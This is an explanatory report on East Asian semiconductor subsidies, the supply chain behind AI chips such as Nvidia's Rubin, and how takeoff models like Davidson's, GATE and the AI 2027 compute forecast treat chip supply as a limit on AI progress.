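# Japanese, South Korean and Taiwanese chip subsidies and the supply of AI chips

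## What goes into an AI chip, and who makes the parts?

Japan, South Korea and Taiwan make most of the advanced processors and memory used for artificial intelligence, and all three governments subsidize that production to keep it at home or expand it. Japan pays large cash grants and has bought shares in a new chipmaker. South Korea relies mostly on tax credits and cheap loans, while Taiwan gives tax credits and arranges land, power and water. The motives are mainly industrial policy and national security, but the subsidies also matter for forecasts of how fast AI could go from useful to transformative, a period forecasters call takeoff. Takeoff models treat the world's supply of AI chips as one limit on progress, so a subsidy raises that limit only if it leads to more finished chips.

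An AI chip combines parts from several companies in several countries, and a shortage of any one part delays the whole chip. Nvidia's Rubin is a convenient example to follow through production. It is an accelerator, a processor for the huge matrix multiplications that AI models consist of. Nvidia announced on November 17, 2026 that the first full racks had shipped. The Vera Rubin platform generated $20 billion in its first quarter of sales, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026).

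### The logic die

The logic die is the piece of silicon that does the calculation. Nvidia designs it but owns no chip factory, or fab, so it hires a foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. The foundry spends three months or more building up transistors and wiring on a wafer, a silicon disc 300 millimetres across. It coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film, projects a pattern onto it, etches the pattern and deposits new material, and repeats this cycle dozens of times. Then it tests the wafer and cuts it into dies.

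The machines that project the pattern can expose an area of at most 26 by 33 millimetres at once, which limits the size of a die. Nvidia therefore builds Rubin from two dies of about the maximum size, placed side by side and linked to work as one processor with 336 billion transistors in total.

A node is the trade name of a generation of chip manufacturing. Rubin is made on the 3nm node of TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*. The number once referred to a length on the chip, but nothing on a 3nm chip measures three nanometres, and a smaller number now just means a newer and denser generation. Reaching a node first doesn't count for much by itself. Samsung and Intel both had 2nm products on the market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). But Samsung still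 needs better yield, the share of dies on a wafer that work. Counterpoint Research, a market-research firm, calls better 2nm yield the key to Samsung winning advanced orders. It puts Samsung's share of foundry revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at 6%, compared with 75% for TSMC and 4% for UMC, which is also Taiwanese.

Those shares cover every kind of chip, including cheap ones made on old nodes. AI chips are made at 5nm and below, where the research group Epoch AI assumes that TSMC has about 90% of world capacity, with a plausible range of 85% to 95%. Most of that capacity is in Taiwan, but TSMC also runs an advanced fab in Arizona. Samsung accounts for most of South Korea's share. Japan has no volume production at these nodes yet.

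### High-bandwidth memory

A processor this fast would be idle much of the time if its data came from ordinary memory. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) solves this by stacking dies of DRAM, the standard working memory of computers. The maker thins the dies and runs thousands of vertical connections through the stack. A base die at the bottom handles traffic between the stack and the processor. Each Rubin has 288 gigabytes of HBM4, the latest generation, in stacks twelve dies high. The chip-research firm SemiAnalysis counts eight stacks per chip, which makes 96 memory dies for every two logic dies.

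Only three companies make HBM in quantity. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* gives SK hynix 50% of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and the American company Micron 18%. SK hynix and Samsung are both South Korean, so the country's companies hold about five-sixths of the market. Samsung may have overtaken SK hynix since then, though that would hardly affect the national share. 권 (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, reported an estimate by the investment firm Bernstein that Samsung took in $8.7 billion from HBM in the third quarter and SK hynix $7.6 billion. Bernstein inferred this from regional export statistics, a rough method.

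The DRAM market as a whole is similar but less lopsided. Samsung had 37.8% of revenue in the third quarter and SK hynix 28.7%, according to figures from the market-research firm TrendForce reported in 박 (2026), *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장*. Taiwan's own memory companies had about 3% on the same figures, mostly from older types of DRAM. Micron's share counts as American, but the company makes much of its DRAM in Taiwan and in Hiroshima, Japan, in fabs that the Taiwanese and Japanese governments have reason to support.

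The division between memory and logic has also become less clear, because the base die under an HBM4 stack is a logic chip. Counterpoint says demand for these dies has helped fill Samsung's 4nm foundry lines. SK hynix, which has no comparable foundry, turned to TSMC for its base dies, so a Korean memory stack can contain a Taiwanese part before it reaches Taiwan.

### Packaging, assembly and the Japanese inputs

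Advanced packaging joins the logic dies and the HBM into one chip. TSMC's main version is CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer* explains that logic and memory lie side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with very dense wiring, because conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between them. The interposer then goes onto a substrate, a sturdier base that brings in power and signals. According to Notebookcheck, Rubin uses a newer variant, CoWoS-L, which has small silicon bridges instead of a single large sheet. A failure at this stage is expensive because the good dies and memory already attached are scrapped with the package.

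Epoch AI considers TSMC to essentially control CoWoS capacity, which makes packaging the step that Taiwanese companies dominate most. Orders that TSMC cannot fill go largely to ASE, another Taiwanese company. In final assembly, manufacturers mount the packages on boards and install the boards in racks, along with cooling, networking and ordinary processors. Each rack holds 72 Rubins. Taiwanese contract manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta do most of this assembly too, though much of the work happens in Mexico and the United States.

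Japan hardly appears in any of these market shares, but it is a major supplier to the fabs. By commonly cited industry estimates, now several years old, Japanese companies supply about half of the world's chipmaking materials and about 30% of the equipment. Shin-Etsu and SUMCO together make roughly half of all blank silicon wafers. In some other products, Japanese companies have a near-monopoly. A handful of them make around 90% of the photoresist (the light-sensitive film) for the most advanced nodes, and Tokyo Electron has a similar share of the machines that apply and develop it. Ajinomoto makes nearly all of the insulating film inside the substrates of high-end processors. TSMC and SK hynix could not run their newest production lines without these suppliers, even if the lines were in another country.

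### From one wafer to finished chips

The industry measures a fab's capacity in wafers per month. To turn wafers into AI chips, Epoch AI uses a simple relation:

wafers needed = chips ÷ (chips' worth of dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

A wafer holds between 57 and 64 Rubin dies of 26 by 33 millimetres, depending on how the grid is placed on it. This estimate uses 60. Epoch AI puts yields at advanced nodes at 50% to 85%, with lower yields for larger dies. Rubin's dies are as large as dies get, but Nvidia can sell a die with a few faulty units by switching those units off. A yield of 60% is therefore a cautious guess. It gives 36 good dies per wafer, enough for 18 chips at two dies each. If packaging then ruins one in twenty chips, about 17 are left.

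These 17 chips are hard to compare with 17 of another model, so analysts convert chip counts into H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's number, excluding any speedup from skipping zeros. By this measure, one million of Google's TPUv7 chips equal 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Nvidia's headline figure for Rubin, 50 petaflops (quadrillions of operations per second), can't be used here because it refers to 4-bit operations. Lockwood, who keeps public notes on supercomputer hardware, lists an early specification of 1.2 exaflops at 8 bits for a rack of 72 Rubins, or 16.7 petaflops per chip. The H100 performs just under 2 petaflops, so a Rubin equals about 8.4 H100s. SemiAnalysis gives 35 petaflops at 4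 bits without the zero-skipping speedup, and halving that to estimate 8-bit performance gives 8.8 H100-equivalents. The table uses 8.5.

| One 300-millimetre wafer of Rubin dies | Low yield | Middle | High yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of dies that work | 50% | 60% | 85% |
| Working dies out of 60 | 30 | 36 | 51 |
| Pairs that go into packaging | 15 | 18 | 25 |
| Finished chips after a 5% packaging loss | 14 | 17 | 24 |
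| H100-equivalents | about 120 | about 145 | about 205 |

A known weakness of the unit is that it compares only arithmetic speed, and does so from paper specifications. A Rubin moves data to and from memory at 22 terabytes per second, between six and seven times the H100's rate, and has 3.6 times as much memory. Nvidia points out that generating a model's answer word by word depends more on memory than on arithmetic, so the figure of 8.5 overstates the Rubin's advantage over the H100 for that job.

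The same wafer also requires other wafers for memory and packaging. Eighteen packages need 144 HBM stacks, or 1,728 DRAM dies. Epoch AI assumes an HBM stack is 11 millimetres square, and about 500 dies of that size fit on a wafer, so the memory needs at least three and a half wafers even if every die works. Notebookcheck puts the area of Rubin's package at four maximum-size dies. Roughly a dozen such packages fit on a packaging wafer, so 18 chips need one and a half. A fab that put 10,000 wafers per month into Rubin could supply about 2 million chips a year, or 17 million H100-equivalents, but only if someone else provided some 35,000 wafers of memory and 15,000 of packaging every month. Zeng (2026), of the market-research firm IDC, reported in March that TSMC had raised its 3nm target to 165,000 wafers per month. Phones and PCs use a large part of that.

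The processed silicon is also cheap. The logic in one Rubin costs around $1,200, based on Epoch AI's estimate of $20,000 for a 3nm wafer. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest AI chip designers spent $52.1 billion on components in 2025, including $7.0 billion on logic, $8.3 billion on packaging and $31.5 billion on HBM, about 60% of the total. How many AI chips a government gets for its money depends a good deal on which of these it pays for.

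### What a fab costs and how long it takes

A leading-edge fab costs $20 billion or more, most of it for equipment. Advanced nodes require lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Each machine costs about $200 million, and a large fab needs many. In April 2024, TSMC put the cost of three fabs at its Arizona site at more than $65 billion. A fab of this kind processes roughly 20,000 to 30,000 wafers per month.

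TSMC's first Arizona fab took four and a half years from its announcement in May 2020 to volume production at the end of 2024. Its first fab in Japan, which uses much older nodes, took about three. Companies move faster when they have an empty building and only need to install machines, and they can add packaging lines even faster. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC expanded its CoWoS packaging from about 39,000 to 66,000 wafers per month during 2025. But a decision in December 2026 to build an advanced fab on a new site would produce wafers only around 2030 or 2031. Packaging, assembly and testing would then take about ten more weeks before the chips are sold.

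### Forms of state support

Governments can lower that cost, or the risk that comes with it, in several ways. A billion dollars means something different in each.

- A cash grant costs the state its full amount and is worth about the same to the firm, less any tax on it and any conditions attached.
- An equity stake gives the state shares in return for its cash, so the true cost is whatever it overpays; the firm gets money that it never has to repay, and its owners give up part of future profits.
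- A loan comes back with interest if all goes well, so the state bears only the interest it forgoes and the risk of default, and the firm gains the difference from what a bank would charge.
- A loan guarantee costs nothing at first and possibly the whole debt later, while the firm gets a lower interest rate, or a loan that no bank would otherwise have made.
- A tax credit costs the state revenue in proportion to what firms invest, often without a ceiling, and helps a firm only once it has tax to pay, unless the law allows a refund.
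- Public provision of land, power and water costs the state the construction and any discount on the price; for the firm the main value may be time, since a fab without a grid connection makes nothing.

To add up different kinds of support, economists convert each into a grant equivalent, the cash grant that would help the firm as much. A company that borrows $1 billion for ten years at 2%, when it would otherwise pay 5%, saves $30 million a year. At a 5% discount rate, those savings are worth about $230 million today, so a headline figure that counts the loan at face value overstates the help more than fourfold. The same loan may be worth far more than $230 million to a young company that no bank would lend to, but it also exposes the state to far more risk.

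The timing of a subsidy matters as well as its form, because an announced total can far exceed actual payments for years. A government may announce a sum years before parliament votes the budget, and agencies commonly release a grant in instalments, as the firm builds and installs its machines. Tax credits arrive later still, after the firm has spent the money and filed its return.

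## How do takeoff models turn chip output into a limit on AI progress?

Before a subsidized fab's wafers can contribute to AI research, other companies have to supply memory and packaging, a data center has to install the finished chips, and an AI developer has to outbid other buyers and use the chips for research instead of serving customers. Takeoff models quantify this chain. They estimate how long AI will take to go from useful to transformative, based largely on how much computing power (compute) the world has.

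The first detailed model of this kind came from Tom Davidson, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, published in January 2023, treats AI capability as rising continuously with training compute. His longer *Takeoff speeds report* distinguishes capability takeoff (what AI systems can do) from impact takeoff (how much they change the world). A fast capability takeoff can produce a slow impact takeoff if regulation slows adoption for decades. Davidson measures impact takeoff by the time it takes world economic growth to go from 5% to 20% a year. For capability takeoff, he mostly uses the time from AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them, weighting each task by what people earned from it in 2020. According to the Astral Codex Ten post *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, he forecast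 that this step would take about three years and that significantly superhuman AI would follow within a year.

This capability measure already includes chip supply. Davidson counts a task as automated only if the world has enough chips to run AI in place of everyone who does it. An AI that could do half of all cognitive work would automate almost nothing if there were only enough chips to run one copy.

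### From installed chips to research progress

The models differ a lot in detail, but a simple version of the chain needs only three equations. The first gives the stock of installed chips:

Q(next year) = (1 − δ) × Q(this year) + N × h

Q is the stock in H100-equivalents, N is the number of AI chips made during the year, h is the number of H100-equivalents per chip, and δ is the share of the old stock that wears out or becomes obsolete. Only part of the stock does AI research:

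K = s × Q

K is research compute and s is the share of the stock that developers use for it. The third equation says how fast research improves the algorithms:

Ȧ = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

A is algorithmic efficiency. When A doubles, a developer needs half as much training compute to reach the same capability. Ȧ is how fast A rises, L is research labor (human or AI), and F combines compute and labor into one quantity of research effort. θ is a scaling constant. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects new progress, and a value below 1 means that each further percentage gain is harder to find. λ is at most 1 and accounts for duplicated work when many researchers work in parallel. The notation follows *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025), and the form is standard in growth economics.

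Developers also need chips for training. A training run that uses T operations has an effective compute of A × T, and in most of the takeoff models, capability depends on this product.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collected rough estimates of several of these quantities in September. Epoch AI estimates that world AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Estimates of algorithmic progress run from about threefold a year for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, to tenfold for all stages together. The share s is much less certain. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the five developers with the most compute together probably account for less than half of the world total, and they use much of that to serve customers.

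### Chips as something money buys

Davidson's model calculates compute from how much the world spends on it and how many operations a dollar buys, without representing fabs. Research on hardware and software increases what a dollar of compute can do. Spending grows faster after a "wakeup", when investors see what AI can do. The investment path depends on settings that users can change, so the model has no single forecast of compute growth. Epoch AI programmed the public version and presents it in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*.

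Davidson discusses how chip factories would respond in a footnote. Once AI adds trillions of dollars to the economy, he writes, demand could push chip prices back up, by an amount that depends on how quickly production can grow. He had not analysed the size of this effect, but concluded that chip supply would be the key bottleneck on how many AIs the world can run. This leaves out an estimate of how quickly production can grow, which is what a chip subsidy is most likely to change. A forum discussion, *Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds (2023)*, also raised dependence on Taiwan's supply chain as a reason to expect slower progress than the model predicts.

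Epoch AI took the approach further in *GATE* (2025), a model of the world economy in which an imaginary planner decides how much to consume and how much to invest in chips, research and other capital. The chip stock changes according to

dQ/dt = I × H − δ × Q

Here Q is measured in operations per year, I is the investment in new compute in dollars, and H is the number of operations per year that one dollar of hardware buys, initially 10^18. Epoch AI cites estimates of around 30% a year for δ. Better hardware raises H, which improves only new chips, while better software makes the whole stock more useful at once.

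*GATE* has no fixed cap on fab output. Rapid expansion simply gets more and more expensive. If g is the year's additions divided by the existing stock, the model's cost formula implies that the last unit of compute costs

(1 + a × g)^(χ − 1)

times the normal price. The parameter a, in years, says how soon expansion becomes difficult, and χ says how steeply the cost then rises. Epoch AI considers values of χ above 2. With a = 1 and χ = 3, chosen here only for illustration, the last chip costs 2.25 times the normal price when the world adds 50% to its stock in a year, four times when it adds 100%, and nine times when it adds 200%. Compute growth is therefore a result of the model, and the planner stops buying when another chip is no longer worth the price.

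The step from compute to automation is simple:

f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (log C − log C₀) / (log C₁ − log C₀)

f is the share of tasks AI can do, f₀ is the share it can do at the start, and C is the effective compute of the largest training run, adjusted upward because a model can do more when it runs for longer. C₀ is the level at which further automation begins and C₁ the level at which AI can do everything. If C₁ is 10,000 times C₀ and f₀ is close to zero, every tenfold increase in effective compute automates another 25% of tasks. A 10% increase automates about 1%.

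One weakness of this setup is that money turns into chips immediately. Epoch AI justifies the steep costs partly by citing lead times of 1.6 to 2.2 years from fab construction to production, but the equation for the stock contains no delay. Those lead times also look short compared with the four and a half years that TSMC's first Arizona fab took. *GATE* lists advanced chip manufacturing among the constraints that its cost curve may not fully capture.

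### Chips as the output of particular factories

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) starts from the output of chip factories instead. It is a supplement to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI research becomes automated and superhuman AI arrives by the end of 2027. Dean expected the world's stock of AI chips to grow from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027, or 2.25-fold a year. Better chips account for a factor of 1.35 a year and a larger area of silicon for 1.65. A common estimate of the brain's computing power implies that a human-level AI needs roughly one H100. If so, the 2027 stock could run about 100 million such AIs, a hundredth of the 10 billion that Davidson suggested as one end point for takeoff.

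The factor of 1.65 comes from packaging and HBM, which Dean expected to limit output. He assumed that raw capacity for both would double every year, but that more difficult manufacturing would reduce this growth by a factor of 1.2. Logic wafers seemed plentiful by comparison, because AI chips had used at most 3% of TSMC's 5nm and 3nm production in 2023 and Dean calculated that they would need no more than about 40% by 2027. He expected wafers to become scarce only after that, slowing the growth of chip production to about 1.25-fold a year.

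Wafers became scarce sooner than that. SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* describes how Nvidia, Google, Amazon and Meta moved to TSMC's 3nm node at about the same time and ran into a shortage. TSMC also plans to expand faster than Dean's long-run figure suggests. TrendForce reports that the company expects capacity for its 2nm node and the successor A16 to grow 70% a year from 2026 to 2028, though a new node starts from a small base. Epoch AI estimates that world computing capacity is growing 3.3-fold a year, well above Dean's 2.25. Dean appears to have underestimated both the growth in total computing capacity and the risk of a wafer shortage.

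The models also differ in whether old chips leave the stock. Dean starts with 40 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, adds 60 million in 2027 and ends with 100 million, so no old chips drop out that year. The 30% depreciation cited in GATE would remove 12 million. Which is more accurate depends on whether owners keep old chips running when compute is scarce.

Dean projects that the leading AI company's share of world compute will rise from about 5% at the end of 2024 to between 15% and 20% by the end of 2027. The company would then use 35% of its compute for research experiments, 20% to generate training data and about 6% to run AI researchers, with most of the rest going to training runs and outside customers. Its experiments would use the equivalent of 5 to 7 million H100s. On these assumptions, only five to seven of every hundred additional chips would run experiments at the leading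 company, unless scarcity or government policy changed who gets them.

In December 2025 the same group, the AI Futures Project, published a successor called the *AI Futures Model*. It has three stages, in which AI first automates coding, then automates research taste (judging which experiments are worth running), and finally improves itself faster and faster, which forecasters call an intelligence explosion. These are all stages of software research, so the model relies on a separate forecast of chip supply.

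### New fabs as the slowest loop

*Three types of intelligence explosion*, published by the research organization Forethought in March 2025, distinguishes three feedback loops through which AI could speed up its own progress. AI can improve AI software, improve chip designs and manufacturing technology, and help produce more chips. The software loop will probably come first and has the shortest delay, since it only requires training a new model. The production loop will probably come last and has the longest delay, since it requires building fabs.

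Forethought derives three possible explosions from these loops: one driven by software improvements alone, one that also needs better chip technology, and one that needs all three loops. The framework uses delays where the other models use price curves or growth rates, and it classifies scenarios more than it forecasts compute. But it shows when a chip subsidy would matter. If software alone is enough, takeoff could be over before a fab begun today produces its first wafer, so only chips already installed or soon to arrive would matter. If software progress stalls, takeoff takes longer and the number of fabs worldwide becomes much more important.

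None of these models represents government spending on chip production separately. Davidson and Dean use total investment or total output, regardless of who pays for it. *GATE* has some policy settings, including a hardware tax, a cap on training runs and a setting that simulates subsidies or taxes on AI research. A user could simulate a fab subsidy by lowering a or χ in the cost formula, but most of the work would be estimating how much to lower them.

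### Does research stall without more chips?

How much an additional chip speeds up AI progress depends on how much research needs compute. Skeptics of an intelligence explosion driven by software alone point out that new ideas need testing, often on large models, so a million AI researchers could end up waiting for the same machines. Others reply that more researchers, or better ones, can design experiments more carefully, choose the promising ones and run them on small models before extrapolating to large ones.

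Economists describe this disagreement with a single number, the elasticity of substitution σ. It appears in the function F from the third equation above:

F = [γ × K^r + (1 − γ) × L^r]^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

γ is the weight of compute in research. If σ is above 1, compute and labor are substitutes, and enough labor can make up for missing compute. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarce one puts a ceiling on research effort. When σ is exactly 1, the function becomes K^γ × L^(1 − γ).

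The difference is very large when AI makes research labor abundant. The table illustrates this with γ = 0.5 and equal starting amounts of compute and labor.

| σ | Research effort with 100 times the labor and the same compute | Further gain from 10% more research compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 times | 9.9% |
| 1 | 10 times | 4.9% |
| 2 | 30 times | 0.9% |

In the first row, even infinitely many researchers could only double the original effort, while adding compute would increase effort almost proportionally. In the last row, extra compute would have little effect.

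AI researchers also run on chips. Once they do nearly all the work, 10% more chips for experiments and 10% more for running researchers together give 10% more research effort in every row. Chips are therefore still valuable when σ is high. At that stage, σ determines whether algorithms can keep improving at an accelerating rate on the chips the world already has.

Whitfill and Wu worked out the conditions for that. With AI able to replace human researchers and the number of chips fixed, explosive growth in A requires:

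- φ + λ > 1 if σ is above 1
- φ + (1 − γ) × λ > 1 if σ equals 1
- φ > 1 if σ is below 1

They consider the last condition fairly implausible because it would also allow a constant number of human researchers to produce an explosion without AI. The first condition is at least possible given existing evidence.

Whitfill and Wu then tried to estimate σ from the behavior of four AI companies, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages in those years. If a company responds to such a change by buying far more compute per researcher, the two are probably easy to substitute for each other. From 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, they got σ = 2.58, which means that labor can readily replace compute.

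A second version gave the opposite answer. Testing an idea for a large model may require a large experiment, so Whitfill and Wu replaced research compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of the newest models. They calculated this number by dividing research compute by training compute. The estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the true value is zero, adding researchers without adding large experiments would achieve nothing.

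Neither estimate is a good basis for a forecast. The companies do not publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu set it at one-third of training compute for every company and year, following a press report about OpenAI in 2024. If the true fraction was different but constant, the estimates would not be affected. If it changed over time, both could be wrong, the second badly so, because it in effect assumes that the number of large experiments never changed. The one-third figure is also doubtful. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later Epoch AI estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and experiments 90%. That is a ratio of nine to one rather than one to three, though the categories may not match exactly.

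### The evidence from 2026

Whitfill and Wu are also among the nine authors of the September 2026 paper, which calls their earlier findings inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues try to avoid estimating σ. They ask instead how much research effort rises when AI becomes a little more capable, since any shortage of compute will show up in that number. AI progress accelerates without growth in outside inputs if

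return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

The first factor is estimated at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year. The third is about 6.5 when capability is measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For the product of the three factors to exceed 1, the second must be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means each additional point on the index must add more than about 15% to research effort.

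The actual figure seems to have been lower. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8 in 2026. In a survey published in April 2026, the company's engineers reported that AI had made them four times as productive, which works out to a productivity gain of 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, so the true figure may be lower still. They conclude that the feedback was getting stronger but was not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration by itself.

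Some of their evidence bears directly on whether labor can replace compute. They report an Anthropic comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview made better AI research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. Better decisions about what to test are one of the main ways labor could reduce the need for compute. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding AI internally had grown a hundredfold in six months. That suggests AI labor has become much more valuable to research, but it also now uses chips that could otherwise run experiments.

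Training compute may be a bottleneck even if experiments are not. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), whose results Cunningham and colleagues discuss, found that algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest training runs but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Some of the gains, then, exist only for developers with enough chips to use them. In an extreme case, capability would follow

C = min(A, T) × T

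where C is now capability. Once A has caught up with T, better algorithms add nothing until someone builds a larger training cluster. Cunningham and colleagues also give a possible answer to this. Researchers may have looked for algorithms that suit large runs because they expected compute to keep growing, and with a fixed supply of chips they would have a reason to look for different ones.

The most recent theoretical work, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026), does not settle the matter. It models when AI can replace human research labor but explicitly leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and training. Evidence is scarce because compute, staff and algorithms have all grown quickly together, leaving hardly any record of frontier research with a fixed number of chips. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a company could create such a record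 by giving its teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and compute. Because this would be expensive, they also suggest surveying research managers about how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

### What a model of chip subsidies would need

Even a good estimate of σ would not show how public money becomes chips. In the most complete version of Cunningham and colleagues' model, AI raises economic output, which then pays for more compute. They assume that new compute rises in proportion to output, but a chip subsidy acts between output and compute, on factories that may be full, unfinished or waiting for machines.

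A model of subsidies would first need to separate the kinds of factory. With the middle yields used earlier for Rubin, one logic wafer requires about 3.5 memory wafers and 1.5 packaging wafers and produces 17 finished chips. Monthly output is then

chips = 17 × min(W, M/3.5, P/1.5)

where W, M and P are the logic, memory and packaging wafers available for Rubin each month. The smallest of the three terms is the binding constraint. If a government pays for more logic wafers while memory is the binding constraint, the number of finished chips stays the same.

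It would also need to compare the subsidized world with the one that would have existed otherwise:

added capacity in year t = α × B(t − τ)

B is the capacity of the subsidized projects that companies start in a given year, α is their additionality, the share of that capacity that companies would not have built without the subsidy, and τ is the delay before production. A subsidized fab with a capacity of 20,000 wafers per month and an additionality of 25% would add 5,000 wafers per month after a four-year delay. Sometimes a subsidy brings a project forward, for example from 2029 to 2027, and it then adds capacity for only two years.

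Both equations leave out a subsidy's effects on other countries. If a subsidized fab in Japan gets lithography machines that would otherwise have gone to Taiwan or Arizona, production moves without increasing, so the model needs to include the equipment supply that countries share and the locations of fabs. Existing regional forecasts estimate where compute will be located rather than where chips are made. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which builds on Dean's work, divides world compute among regions partly by announced data center projects, whose chips may come from anywhere.

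Finally, the model would need probabilities for different takeoff dates, because a fab that opens in 2031 supplies no chips for a takeoff that ends in 2029.

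## Which inputs limit AI chip output in 2026?

Shortages of advanced packaging and 3nm wafers limited AI chip output most in 2026, and a shortage of memory limited it almost as much. A government that subsidizes a fab opening in 2028 or later is betting on which input will be scarce by then.

### World output and its growth

Epoch AI estimates AI chip sales from designers' revenue, prices and reports of shipments. In January 2026, its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the computing power of all AI chips sold at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. By November, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. Applying that rate to the January figure gives about 39 million at the end of 2026, which implies that chipmakers added roughly 24 million during the year. The true number could be several million higher or lower, because 15 million was a minimum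 and the two estimates may cover different months. The 39 million total is close to Dean's forecast of 40 million for the same date.

The computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports 3.3-fold annual growth, but that figure is for total capacity since 2022 and includes the rush of 2023, when quarterly additions grew about sixfold. The 2.5-fold rate is a better starting point for a forecast from 2026 onward. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had not yet booked any revenue from its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July.

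Wafer supply grows far more slowly than this. TSMC said in October that its total capacity had historically grown by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage each year (박, 2026, *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*). Most of the growth in computing power must therefore have come from better chips and AI taking a larger share of advanced wafers. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 Google TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the second, and that their combined computing power doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents because the average chip was more powerful.

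AI's share of advanced wafers has less room to grow. High-performance computing, which includes AI chips and server processors, brought in 68% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter and smartphones only 21%, according to 张's *台积电法说会*. As less capacity remains to shift from other products to AI chips, making more AI chips will require more fabs.

### Why the scarcest input sets output

Each logic wafer of Rubin dies needs about 3.5 memory wafers and 1.5 packaging wafers, so whichever of the three runs out first limits output. For illustration, suppose 30,000 logic wafers, 84,000 memory wafers and 42,000 packaging wafers are available for Rubin each month. The memory is enough for 24,000 logic wafers and the packaging for 28,000. Nvidia can therefore use only 24,000 logic wafers, which yield 408,000 Rubins a month at 17 chips per wafer.

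| Added each month | Logic wafers Nvidia can use | Finished Rubins per month |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24,000 | 408,000 |
| 10,000 logic wafers | 24,000 | 408,000 |
| 10,000 packaging wafers | 24,000 | 408,000 |
| 7,000 memory wafers | 26,000 | 442,000 |
| 21,000 memory wafers | 28,000 | 476,000 |
| 21,000 memory wafers and 3,000 packaging wafers | 30,000 | 510,000 |

In this example, extra memory raises output, but tripling the extra memory only doubles the gain, because there is only enough packaging for 28,000 logic wafers.

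A shortage of cheap parts can stop production just as a shortage of expensive ones can. *AI瓶颈大辩论*, by 鲍, reports a September podcast debate between the analysts Ben Bajarin and Jay Goldberg, in which a shortage of substrates, ceramic capacitors or wafer testing was described as enough to hold up everything else. TSMC's chairman and chief executive, C.C. Wei, told analysts in July that chip testers had become scarce too (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026).

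The proportions of inputs are strict from month to month but more flexible over a year or two. Designers can put less memory on a chip, and TSMC can convert machines from one node to another. AI companies can also outbid other buyers, so a shortage of an input that phones and AI chips share may reduce phone output and barely affect AI chip output. High prices for an input therefore don't prove that it limits AI chip output.

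### 3nm and 2nm wafers

TSMC's 3nm lines were running above 100% of their rated capacity by May, and customers had booked its 2nm capacity through 2028, according to Huxiu's *AI“芯片荒”蔓延，或成中美科技角力“最大变量* (2026). The company normally stops expanding a node once it reaches its target capacity, but it has made an exception for 3nm, whose target is 165,000 wafers per month.

Estimates of the shortage vary widely. Huxiu put demand for TSMC's advanced nodes at about three times capacity. On the July call, a Deutsche Bank analyst said his team assumed demand at 3nm and below was 30% to 50% above supply, and asked whether the gap was actually much larger. Wei said only that it was "very big".

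Part of the difference may come from how literally people take customers' orders. Wei said he thought every customer told him the truth, but that "all the truth together is not a truth", because each one expects to win. TSMC therefore discounts customers' requests and checks the progress of their data centers. A ratio of three to one seems to reflect the total that customers requested more than the number of chips they could install.

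TSMC has responded with the largest investment program in its history. On July 16 it raised its guidance for 2026 capital spending to $60 billion to $64 billion, up from $52 billion to $56 billion in January. It spent about $41 billion in 2025. Advanced nodes get 70% to 80% of the 2026 budget, or $42 billion to $51 billion. Wei said the increase was mainly due to growing demand and secondarily to higher equipment prices, so some of the added spending will not add capacity.

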